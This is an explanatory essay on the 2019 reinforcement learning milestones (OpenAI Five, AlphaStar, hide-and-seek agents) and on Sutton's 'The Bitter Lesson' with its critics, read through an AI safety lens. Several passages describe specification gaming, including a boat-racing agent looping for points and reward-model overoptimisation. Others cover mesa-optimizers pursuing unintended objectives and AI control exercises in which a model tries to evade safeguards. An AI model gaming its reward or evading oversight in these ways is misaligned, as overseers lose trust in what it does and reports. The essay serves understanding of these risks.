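# The AI capability milestones of 2019 and how safety researchers read them

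## Reinforcement learning in 2019 and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. In 2019 two laboratories, OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London, applied it on a very large scale, and five of their systems reached new heights in video games, board games and robotics. That spring one of the founders of the field also published a short essay on why such systems tend to win. Researchers in AI safety, who study how capable AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it, treated the systems and the essay alike as evidence about what was coming. In order of date:

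- 24 January: DeepMind showed AlphaStar, which had beaten two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II.
- 13 March: Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods fed with computing power beat built-in human knowledge.
- 13 April: OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2.
- 17 September: OpenAI published its hide-and-seek agents, which had learned to use boxes and ramps as tools.
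- 15 October: OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube.
- 19 November: DeepMind published MuZero, which mastered chess, Go, shogi and Atari games without a copy of their rules to plan with.

### Some terms

A reinforcement learning agent observes, acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. The designers choose what earns reward; in a game, it may be just a point for a win. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In these systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

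In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. It can keep playing new games as long as there is computing power to run them. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a system.

Safety researchers use the term "specification gaming" for scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, without finishing the race. Another of their terms is "instrumental goal", which means a goal an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, remarked in his Alignment Newsletter in March 2019 that the common instrumental goals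 "almost by definition" increase the ability to satisfy many different goals. People therefore expect them in agents built for quite different purposes.

"Risks from Learned Optimization", published by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors in June 2019, introduced the term mesa-optimizer. Training is a search for a network that scores well. Hubinger and his co-authors pointed out that the network might itself search, weighing possible actions against its own objective, and that nothing guarantees this objective matches the one used in training. If every maze in training has a green door at its exit, a network that looks for exits and a network that looks for green doors earn the same reward. Nobody can tell them apart until they are given a maze with the green door somewhere else.

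### What Sutton argued

Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and in 2019 he worked at the University of Alberta and DeepMind. His essay, about a page and a half long, begins with the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He argues that researchers nonetheless work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case almost the only way to improve performance would be to build in human knowledge of the problem. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available.

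Sutton thinks that building in human knowledge and using more computation conflict in practice, though researchers could in principle do both. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they grow attached to the approach they have worked on. He also argues that built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it less able to use extra computation. Most of his argument depends on this last point, because without it researchers could add human knowledge to a method and still benefit fully from more computation.

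His evidence is historical. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later. Researchers first tried to use human insight to avoid search, but success came from search at scale and from self-play, through which the program learned to judge positions. In speech recognition, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods (hidden Markov models) that did much more computation, in a 1970s competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. Deep learning later went further in the same direction. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or hand-designed image features. Modern networks use none of these, and retain "only the notions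 of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

Sutton's critics immediately noticed that he makes a concession in that last clause, because people designed convolution into the network. Convolution means applying the same small filter at every position in an image, so that the network treats a cat in the left corner like a cat in the right one.

Sutton concludes from these cases that building in knowledge always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher, but later plateaus and even holds progress back, and that the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of scaling search and learning. He argues that the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space, objects, other agents or symmetry, are endlessly complex because the world is, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to write them down. Instead, they should build in only "meta-methods", general procedures with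 which an agent can work out that complexity for itself. He wants agents that can discover as people do, and he thinks that building in people's discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works.

### An eightfold head start

"The Bitter Lesson" contains no figures, but a simple model can illustrate its argument. Suppose a team builds its knowledge of a game into a program, which then plays as well as a general learning method would with eight times the compute. The general method catches up when compute has grown eightfold, which takes three doublings. If the built-in knowledge is worth a factor of *k* in compute, and compute doubles every *T* years, the general method catches up after *T* × log₂ *k* years.

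The argument then depends on how quickly training compute doubles. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used to train well-known systems, either by counting operations or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and a guess at how much of their capacity was used. AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute. Over that period compute doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years between 1959 and 2012. OpenAI aimed to be right only within a factor of two or three for each system, but an error of that size is small compared with a 300,000-fold increase. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling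 every 5.2 months.

| What grows | Doubling time | Wait for an eightfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation at the pace of Moore's law | 2 years | 6 years |
| Largest training runs from 2012 (OpenAI) | 3.4 months | about 10 months |
| Frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | about 16 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | about 5 years |

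The bottom row is closest to Sutton's argument, which relies on falling prices. The short doubling times in the middle come largely from spending. OpenAI attributed the rise after 2012 mainly to researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. A university group on a flat budget therefore waits about five years for the increase in compute that a leading company gets in sixteen months. Companies also face a limit on how long they can train. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, longer training has supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018, but runs beyond roughly nine months are uneconomical, and frontier systems should reach that limit around 2027.

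The calculation assumes that the specialised program gains nothing from extra compute. If it does gain, the result can be reversed. For example, if built-in knowledge is worth a factor of eight at every scale, both methods improve together and the general one never catches up. Sutton's argument requires the head start to shrink, and his evidence that it does is the historical cases. Even these are not entirely clear-cut, since chess programs with hand-written rules for judging positions kept getting stronger on faster machines for decades after 1997.

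### Brooks, Welling and Whiteson

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) argues that machine learning still depends on human ingenuity, only in different places. People designed convolution, and making a network learn it from scratch would multiply the cost of training. People also choose the architecture for each problem, label the training images and design the special chips. He gives the example of a stop sign with some tape on it, which one network for self-driving cars classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver makes that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in any light. Brooks sees gathering enough labelled pictures to teach a network the same thing as another way of building in human knowledge.

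Brooks also objects to the resources that training and running networks require. Networks need up to billions of examples where a person may need a handful, and only very large companies can pay for the training. A self-driving car's computers draw about 2,500 watts and a human brain 20. Moore's law was also slowing, and some chip architects reported that the doubling time for a single chip was heading from one year towards twenty. The point about who can pay has held up well, and OpenAI recommended more public funding for academic AI research on similar grounds. The forecast about chips has not held up, at least for AI, where performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years, though some of that gain comes from the specialised hardware that Brooks counted as human design.

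Of the objections to Sutton's essay, Max Welling's has held up best. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, quotes Welling, of the University of Amsterdam, calling the trade-off between bias and variance the most fundamental lesson of machine learning. A model with few built-in assumptions can fit almost anything, so with little data it fits accidents of the sample. Built-in assumptions make the model more stable, but they are wrong in places. With enough data you can leave human assumptions out, and without it "you will need to use human-knowledge to fill the gaps". Welling gives self-driving as an example of a field where the gaps remain. Go offers unlimited data, because a program can always play another game. Whether Sutton is right therefore depends on how much data each domain offers.

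A later result in vision fits Welling's account. In October 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained image classifiers with almost none of the built-in structure of convolution. These did worse than convolutional networks when trained on ordinary data sets, but as well or better when trained on about 300 million images. Brooks was right that convolution was human knowledge, but classifiers could do without it given enough images, as Sutton had argued.

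Shimon Whiteson of Oxford objected to Sutton's account of the history. In a Twitter thread quoted in issue #10 of the newsletter Dynamically Typed, he pointed to convolution in vision and recurrence in language as human ideas that the successful systems depend on. He said that researchers tried many things and threw away the 99% that failed, but that the remaining 1% is as crucial to modern AI as the computing power.

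Shah answered Sutton in the Alignment Newsletter that same month. He saw no real conflict between aiming for algorithms that can use large amounts of compute and building as much knowledge into those algorithms as researchers like. He thought researchers could have used this criterion to identify much past work as misguided before the results were in, without rejecting any of the major advances. His reading is sensible but milder than the essay, in which Sutton says to stop building in ideas about space and symmetry. Convolution is such an idea. Beren Millidge (2020), in *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson*, made the same point as Shah more forcefully. He argued that most advances came from inventing new structures that can put compute to use, and that the older recurrent networks did far worse than transformers (the design behind today's language models) even with substantially more compute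 and data.

Shah's own complaint was that Sutton leaves out data. Compute was growing much faster than data in 2019, so breakthroughs came on problems where the data had existed for years or a simulator could produce it, once someone applied enough compute and engineering. An observer of those breakthroughs will conclude that compute is what matters, because they don't include the problems that still lack data.

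Sutton's list is also selective in favouring problems with well-defined metrics. Katherine Bailey, whose reply Dynamically Typed also quotes, noted that any metric for AI has to be well defined, and that this favours search and learning whether or not anything we would call intelligence is involved. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, adds that a poor metric can be gamed. Gaming the system is harmless in chess, where the rules are airtight, but most organisations cannot define good work, let alone measure it. A method that improves with compute also gets better at finding differences between what its designers measured and what they wanted.

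### Two conclusions for safety

One conclusion was that forecasts of AI should be based on compute. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who wrote OpenAI's analysis, had reached it before Sutton's essay appeared. They called compute "unusually quantifiable" compared with data and algorithms, and argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid growth made it critical to start work on safety and misuse at once. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, took the essay as support. Clark (2019) wrote in *Import AI 138* that if compute is the main thing that unlocks new abilities, the strategy and geopolitics of AI will reorganise around it. The Alignment Newsletter included an early example of a compute-based forecast that March. Users of the prediction site Metaculus estimated when $10,000 of compute would be enough to train a superhuman StarCraft II agent with no hard-coded knowledge of the game.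 Their median was 2026, with a 50% chance that the date would fall between 2021 and 2037. The supporting model combined falling hardware prices with a yearly doubling in how efficiently algorithms learn.

Beren would object to that second ingredient. Newer methods had steadily reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, and he could not see how Sutton's framework could account for that. Others doubted the trend itself. Willison (2024), summarizing an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, reported that by December 2024 the dominant view was that making models bigger had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and that companies would instead use computation when a model is in use, letting it "think" before it responds. Progress then sped up. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first such reasoning models in September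 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. So compute continued to improve capabilities, but a forecaster who watched only the size of training runs would probably have expected less progress than occurred. In Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026), Joy Buchanan accepts that scaling works but argues that it leaves errors unpredictable, so a business cannot judge a model's usefulness from its benchmark scores. She also thinks more scaling alone is unlikely to produce superintelligence.

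The other conclusion is that if hand-written knowledge loses to learning, a safety technique that depends on hand-writing an AI's concepts or values will end up attached to systems nobody uses. In *The Sweet Lesson*, Jesse Hoogland argues that solutions to AI safety should therefore improve with compute. One of his examples is debate, in which AI assistants argue against each other and a longer, deeper debate should give more confidence that they are honest. Another is AI control, in which a red team and a blue team play out a model's attempts to evade its safeguards, and more play gives a better estimate of how often an attempt would succeed. These methods help only if the result they approach with unlimited compute is safe, and Hoogland says theorists should check this. He contrasts this work with older theory, which began from a list of what an ideal agent should be able to do, and suspects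 that the field needs both.

A reader of *The Sweet Lesson* raised reinforcement learning from human feedback as a difficult case for its argument. This method trains a model against a second network, the reward model, which predicts what people will approve of. With more optimisation, the predicted approval keeps rising, but the true quality eventually falls. This is specification gaming, and more compute makes it worse unless some of the compute goes into a larger reward model, which narrows the gap. A 2021 issue of Shah's newsletter, *The case for practicing alignment work on GPT-3*, stated more bluntly that scaling alone "increases raw capabilities without improving alignment".

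The claim that hand-written design has no future in alignment looks less secure now than in 2019. Anthropic steers its model Claude with a written constitution. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso as saying that a model trained on human text "understands human values fairly innately now", and Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view. People write the principles, and the model can follow them because it has already learned what words like "harmless" mean. Sutton's critics could fairly call that built-in knowledge. But a model can understand a value without acting on it. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) stress that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. They conclude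 that testing cannot give enough assurance, and that alignment needs a theory of how the structure of the data shapes the structure of the model.

### Language models and Sutton's doubts

The essay's reputation grew with language models. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for these models. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They found that when model size and data are well chosen, loss falls as a power of training compute, roughly *L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05), so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The relation held over many orders of magnitude. Sutton had described a historical tendency, whereas laboratories could use these curves to plan. The AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French research centre, gives the example of deciding whether to spend a fixed budget on a 20-billion-parameter model that sees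 40% of the data or one ten times larger that sees 4%. GPT-3 followed within months of the scaling laws paper. Marcus writes in *Game over for pure LLMs* that advocates of scaling "love the essay, and refer to it often". He admires it too, but thinks it is overstated and "fatally flawed".

Sutton did not join the advocates. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, he said, but "they're also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether they would reach the limits of their data and lose out to systems that learn from experience, which he and David Silver had called for in an essay that spring.

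Sutton's doubt about language models is hard to reconcile with his 2019 essay. The essay counts speech recognition among the successes of general methods and credits "learning on huge training sets", which consisted of speech that people had transcribed. The vision networks learned from pictures that people had labelled. If human data disqualifies language models, it also casts doubt on speech recognition and vision, leaving only chess and Go of his four original examples. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, traces the confusion to those games. A simulator generates game data automatically and of uniform quality, whereas people had to write every text. She compares the current practice of selecting training data to suit chosen benchmarks with the older practice of writing patterns by hand, and argues that scaling has deepened the dependence on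 human knowledge. Reasoning models weaken her case somewhat because they also practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, which supplies data much as a game does, but they still start from a network trained on human text.

In July 2026 Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to found his own, Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) writes in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that the company aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the figure Brooks had cited against him seven years before. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast with his co-founder, Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. That month he also restated the bitter lesson at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference and presented his design for an agent that sets its own subproblems. Hu (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* that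 Sutton admitted he cannot build this agent yet and said general AI may take five, ten or even twenty years.

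## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: professional play in StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games with professional players and large prizes. Both are harder for computers than chess in ways that also matter outside games. Players act continuously instead of taking turns, most of the map is hidden from them, and the benefit of a decision may not appear for many minutes. A chess game lasts about 80 moves, whereas OpenAI's agents made about 20,000 decisions in a game of Dota 2. OpenAI relied mostly on self-play at very large scale. DeepMind first trained agents on human games, then trained a population of them to find each other's weaknesses.

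### Ten months of Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the other side's main building, the Ancient. OpenAI Five was one policy with about 159 million weights, and a separate copy of it played each hero on the team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run that lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. In 80% of the training games the latest policy played itself, and in the rest it played older versions.

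A policy that starts by acting at random learns little from wins alone, so the team also rewarded it for things like collecting resources. They chose these rewards from their own knowledge of the game and subtracted whatever the opposing side earned. Later rewards counted for less than immediate ones. If each step of *T* seconds multiplies the value of future reward by γ, the agent's effective horizon is *T*/(1 − γ) seconds. Most training used a horizon of about three minutes. When the team lengthened it to between six and twelve minutes, an already skilled agent won more often, so the method could connect actions with quite distant results. OpenAI (2019) had expected to need new algorithms for planning over such long periods, but found that it mainly needed scale, much as Sutton would have predicted.

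In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two games to top players (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018). The team kept training it until it had used eight times as much compute. By April 2019 the policy had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, and on 13 April it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, pointed out that OG had slipped to about eleventh in one world ranking by then. He didn't think this mattered, because more training had so far been enough to get from nearly professional to professional level.

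The restrictions on the game matter more. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes, which allows about 4.9 million pairings of two teams, against roughly 22 quadrillion with the full set. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units, and used hand-written scripts to choose what the heroes bought. The team tried training OpenAI Five with up to 25 heroes. Its play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players but was improving too slowly to be ready for the match, and OpenAI had not worked out why.

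While training OpenAI Five, the team changed the game version or the network more than twenty times and carried the weights over each time. Afterwards they trained a new agent from scratch on the final setup. This took two months and about a fifth of the original run's compute, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. OpenAI later used the same training system for its robot hand.

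### Four days against the public

Two games against one team cannot show whether a system has weaknesses that a cleverer opponent would find. Players had already found such weaknesses in OpenAI's earlier one-on-one bot. *More on Dota 2* describes how some players lured the computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower fell.

From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five in an event called Arena. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the 7,257 games, which were played by 3,193 teams. Berner and colleagues note that people abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, some before play began. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

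Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of them. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, that team avoided the large team fights in which OpenAI Five excelled. Its players pushed along separate lanes, stopped enemy creeps from reaching their base and used invisibility, which the agents had not learned to handle, to attack buildings and escape. OpenAI Five was also slow to defend its Ancient. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that an agent could learn to deal with invisibility but that training would never fix the scripted parts.

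Brockman still found the result encouraging. PCGamesInsider.biz quotes him as saying that nobody had found the easy exploits that hand-programmed bots suffer from, which gave more confidence that future AI could be made robust. He was right that the exploit wasn't easy, since the winning strategy took skill and coordination. But ten wins in a row against a system that loses one game in 170 cannot be luck. In the four days available, that team had found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly.

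### League training

StarCraft II is usually played by two people. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (October 2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network on 971,000 recorded human games to predict what the human would do next. This imitation alone produced a player better than 84% of ranked humans.

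AlphaStar needed the human games because trial and error is a poor way to explore strategies in StarCraft II. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse the first few hundred times it tries aircraft, so it stops trying them. DeepMind penalised the agents for straying too far from human-like play and rewarded them for following openings taken from human games. In a smaller experiment, an agent with no human data scored 149 on the team's internal scale, while the game's own "very easy" opponent scored 418. Imitation alone scored 936, and reinforcement learning with full use of human data scored 1,540. This reliance on human data makes AlphaStar awkward evidence for Sutton.

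DeepMind's *AlphaStar: Grandmaster level in StarCraft II* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain another problem with self-play. If an agent mostly plays rock, its next version learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the next returns to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the agent doesn't improve overall. StarCraft II units form similar cycles. Stalkers beat Void Rays, Void Rays beat Immortals, and Immortals beat Stalkers.

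An older remedy is to train against a mixture of all past versions. Against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, always choosing paper gains nothing. In StarCraft II, though, an agent would waste most of its games on old versions it already beats. DeepMind therefore favored opponents that the agent often lost to. An opponent that the agent beats with probability *x* gets a weight of (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a larger *p* concentrates training on the hardest opponents. With *p* = 2 and three past opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games.

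League training adds exploiters, opponents that look for weaknesses in other agents rather than trying to play well overall. The main agents try to beat everyone in the league. Main exploiters play only against the main agents and can use any strategy that beats them, while league exploiters look for strategies that would beat the whole population. The exploiters periodically restart from the imitation network, which keeps them looking for new strategies. DeepMind trained three main agents, one for each race, alongside nine exploiters for 44 days, and saved almost 900 versions as opponents. In the smaller experiment, adding exploiters raised the main agent's score from 1,540 to 1,824.

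DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online server, where it reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings are at Grandmaster level and above those of 99.8% of some 90,000 ranked European players. Under the team's rating formula, a player with the Protoss rating would beat one with the Zerg rating about 78% of the time. The professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who advised DeepMind and is a co-author, was rated about 6,330, so AlphaStar was roughly his equal when playing its best race. Few opponents played it more than once, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit it in repeated games.

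### The dispute about speed

The version DeepMind showed in January 2019 played under looser conditions. It used only Protoss, on one map, and could see everything its units saw without moving a camera. It won 5–0 against TLO and then against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the strongest Protoss players, by the same score. DeepMind's *AlphaStar: Mastering the real-time strategy game StarCraft II* (2019) attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking, because AlphaStar took fewer actions per minute than either man.

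In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) looked at what those actions were. He worked for AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress. In the second game, MaNa was fastest early on, while switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar was fastest in battle, and it aimed every command precisely. Korzekwa compared these bursts with 15 recorded games between professionals.

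| Actions per minute | AlphaStar | Human players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average, all January matches (DeepMind) | 277 | 390 (MaNa) |
| Average, second game against MaNa (Korzekwa) | 180 | 270 (MaNa) |
| Fastest five seconds of that game (Korzekwa) | 495 | 615 (MaNa) |
| Fastest five seconds in combat (Korzekwa) | above 500 on six occasions | usually 200–350 |

Korzekwa was not confident that any professional exceeded 400 to 450 useful actions per minute in combat, and one had won a tournament game with a combat peak of 215. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed. He is not an expert at the game and judged by eye which moments counted as combat, but the gap between AlphaStar and the professionals is wide enough that a fair amount of error would not close it.

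A former semi-professional who had ranked as Grandmaster replied that the complaint was based on a misunderstanding of StarCraft. He argued that players are limited by how fast they can decide, since anyone can tap keys 600 times a minute when there is nothing to decide. He said professionals beat amateurs because years of practice let them find the right move in milliseconds, and AlphaStar had more of the same skill. In his view, people who wanted to test long-term planning should have picked another game. I think both sides can be right about AlphaStar and still disagree about what the match was supposed to measure. Other players noted that AlphaStar's large Stalker armies beat Immortals, the unit that should defeat them, so fast control had made part of the strategy unnecessary.

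For the October version, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and gave it a camera that took actions to move. In the online games Korzekwa saw before the paper appeared, its speed peaked at about 380 actions per minute, outside combat. TLO said it no longer felt superhuman and sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places. DeepMind also found that raising the speed limit made agents weaker, and suggested that they then spent their training perfecting unit control instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

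### What forecasters had expected

In 2016 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when a program would beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time while seeing only the screen. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2021. AlphaStar came two years earlier, but it did not meet the condition because it read lists of units and their properties instead of seeing only the screen. Korzekwa also questioned 20 acquaintances and colleagues soon after the January matches, and the median respondent had expected such a result around that time.

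Early in 2019, Metaculus users gave a median probability of 66% that an agent at least as good as AlphaStar would play under uncontroversial, human-like speed limits by the end of the year. The October version of AlphaStar played under such limits, but it is less clear whether it was as good, since DeepMind had estimated the rating of the agents that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000.

Progress at the highest level of play was slower than these forecasts suggest. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, published by Tencent in 2023) describes an agent that improved on AlphaStar with far less compute. The agent, which also read the game's data directly, won 35 games and lost 30 against four professionals.

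### Does AlphaStar reason about causes?

A few days after the October paper, the LessWrong user orthonormal (2019) argued in *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* that AlphaStar mattered less than it seemed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. He praised DeepMind for getting reinforcement learning to work at all with so many possible actions, but he thought that AlphaStar executed a few solid plans extremely well and hardly adapted to its opponent. A human player considers how the opponent could respond to a plan and changes the plan if needed. In the league, agents with better plans replaced agents that lost, and no agent had to work out why the losing plans failed.

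His best evidence was the placement of buildings, where the whole layout matters far more than any one building. In one game AlphaStar walled in its own new units with its factories. Terran factories can lift off and fly out of the way, but AlphaStar destroyed one and began rebuilding it on the same spot before the units could leave. A reader wondered whether the version trained only by imitation had played this game. Another checked the recordings and found that the version was from partway through league training.

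Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, noted that the network inside DeepMind's Go program played at professional level even without tree search, in positions that had not come up in training, and asked how that differed from reasoning. Causal reasoning looked to him like "just another type of computation", which training could eventually find. He thought the open questions were how large a network would have to be to compete with a human and whether it could learn by copying people instead of by reinforcement learning. He guessed that it would need between a trillion and a quadrillion weights, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million. orthonormal agreed that existing methods might work with a prohibitive amount of computation, but expected that a practical system would need a new kind of architecture.

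orthonormal had also accused DeepMind of giving up while appearing to claim victory, but he soon withdrew this after a newer version of AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four games out of five. He kept the rest of his argument because AlphaStar still left gaps in its defences, and in the game it lost, it kept building the same early units long after Serral had moved to stronger ones. Another reader noted that Serral had played without warming up or using his own equipment, and that a streamer at the same event won seven games out of ten.

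A year later orthonormal extended the claim to GPT-3, saying that it too had nothing like a causal model. That claim has not held up well. By late 2026, models trained first on human text and then by reinforcement learning prove theorems that had been open for decades and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Both require working out the consequences of a step before taking it. Christiano's guess that copying people might be enough to get most of the way looks good. orthonormal's claim was stronger for AlphaStar itself, which had no equivalent of the written reasoning that current models produce before they answer. He was also right that it lacked a decent response to strategies its league had never produced.

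### Does a league make AI safer?

DeepMind suggested in January 2019 that league training could help make AI safer. Professionals had always beaten StarCraft programs by provoking mistakes, and league training finds the approaches least likely to go wrong. DeepMind hoped to use it in "safety-critical domains like energy", where rare cases matter.

Research on adversarial policies gives reason for doubt. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular agent fail rather than to play well in general. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave and colleagues trained such opponents against simulated robots that had learned by self-play to wrestle, to kick a ball past a goalkeeper or to run past a blocker. The attackers won without doing anything recognisable as defence. Some collapsed into odd postures on the ground, and the other robot stumbled. The victim played much better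 when the researchers hid the attacker's position from it, so seeing the posture was causing the failures.

A main exploiter is an adversarial policy that belongs to the training process, so DeepMind could reply that its league already contained the remedy. That reply depends on the exploiters finding the weaknesses that matter. Vinyals and colleagues saw the main exploiters win less often as training went on, and took this as a sign that the main agents had become robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline when they rebuilt the system, but concluded that the exploiters had lost the ability to find weaknesses that were still there. AlphaStar's games against people support Huang and colleagues' interpretation. Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the enemy's base. DeepMind had included a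 cannon rush among the 17 strategies it used to test robustness, but the test used agents from its own training, and people evidently played the strategy differently.

Go is a harder test because its best programs are far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading program, running at superhuman settings. The attacker plays Go badly but wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help, and the attack also worked on other strong programs.

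Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of the attack, alternating between training attackers and training the defender, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. Alternating between attackers and defender is close to what a league does. Go is also about as favourable a setting for a defender as possible, because the rules are fixed and the program is superhuman on average. DeepMind's own experiments show that its method makes agents more robust, but the Go results make it hard to believe that the method could make them safe against an opponent who keeps looking for weaknesses.

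### Playing with people

Most uses people want from AI involve helping someone, and self-play has a different weakness when agents must work with people. Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Berkeley studied it in 2019 with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen to make and serve onion soup. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. The researchers also trained an agent alongside a model that imitated recorded human players, and that agent did better with real people.

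The difference between competing and cooperating explains this. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that guarantees a draw against a perfect opponent will do at least as well against one who blunders. Cooperation offers no such guarantee. Suppose two cooks in a ring-shaped corridor must walk in the same direction to avoid blocking each other. An agent trained by self-play may learn to go clockwise and succeed every time. Paired with a person who is equally likely to go either way, the same agent fails half the time, even though it played perfectly in training.

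OpenAI Five seemed to be a counterexample, because to OpenAI's surprise it could play in a team with humans despite having trained only with copies of itself. People played 34,466 of these cooperative games during the Arena weekend, and OpenAI's testers said they felt supported by their teammates and learned from them. The commentator Sheever enjoyed her game too, although she said she hadn't known what she was doing and a hero controlled by OpenAI Five died trying to help her. These players described how the games felt, whereas Carroll and Shah measured how well the pairs did. Dota 2 is also more forgiving than cooking in a narrow kitchen, because four strong players can make up for a weak one.

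## Hide-and-seek and the Rubik's cube hand: behaviour nobody programmed

Unlike AlphaStar, which began by copying people, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had no human examples to learn from. They received no reward for handling the objects around them, but they learned to build shelters, climb ramps and ride on boxes. A month later OpenAI showed a robot hand that adjusted to a Rubik's cube while handling it, using a procedure it had learned in training, not one engineers had written.

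### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

The game takes place in a simulated arena with walls, ramps and movable boxes. Each team has one to three agents, who can push objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. A perfect game for the hiders therefore earns them 144 points and the seekers −144. Neither team gets points for touching a box.

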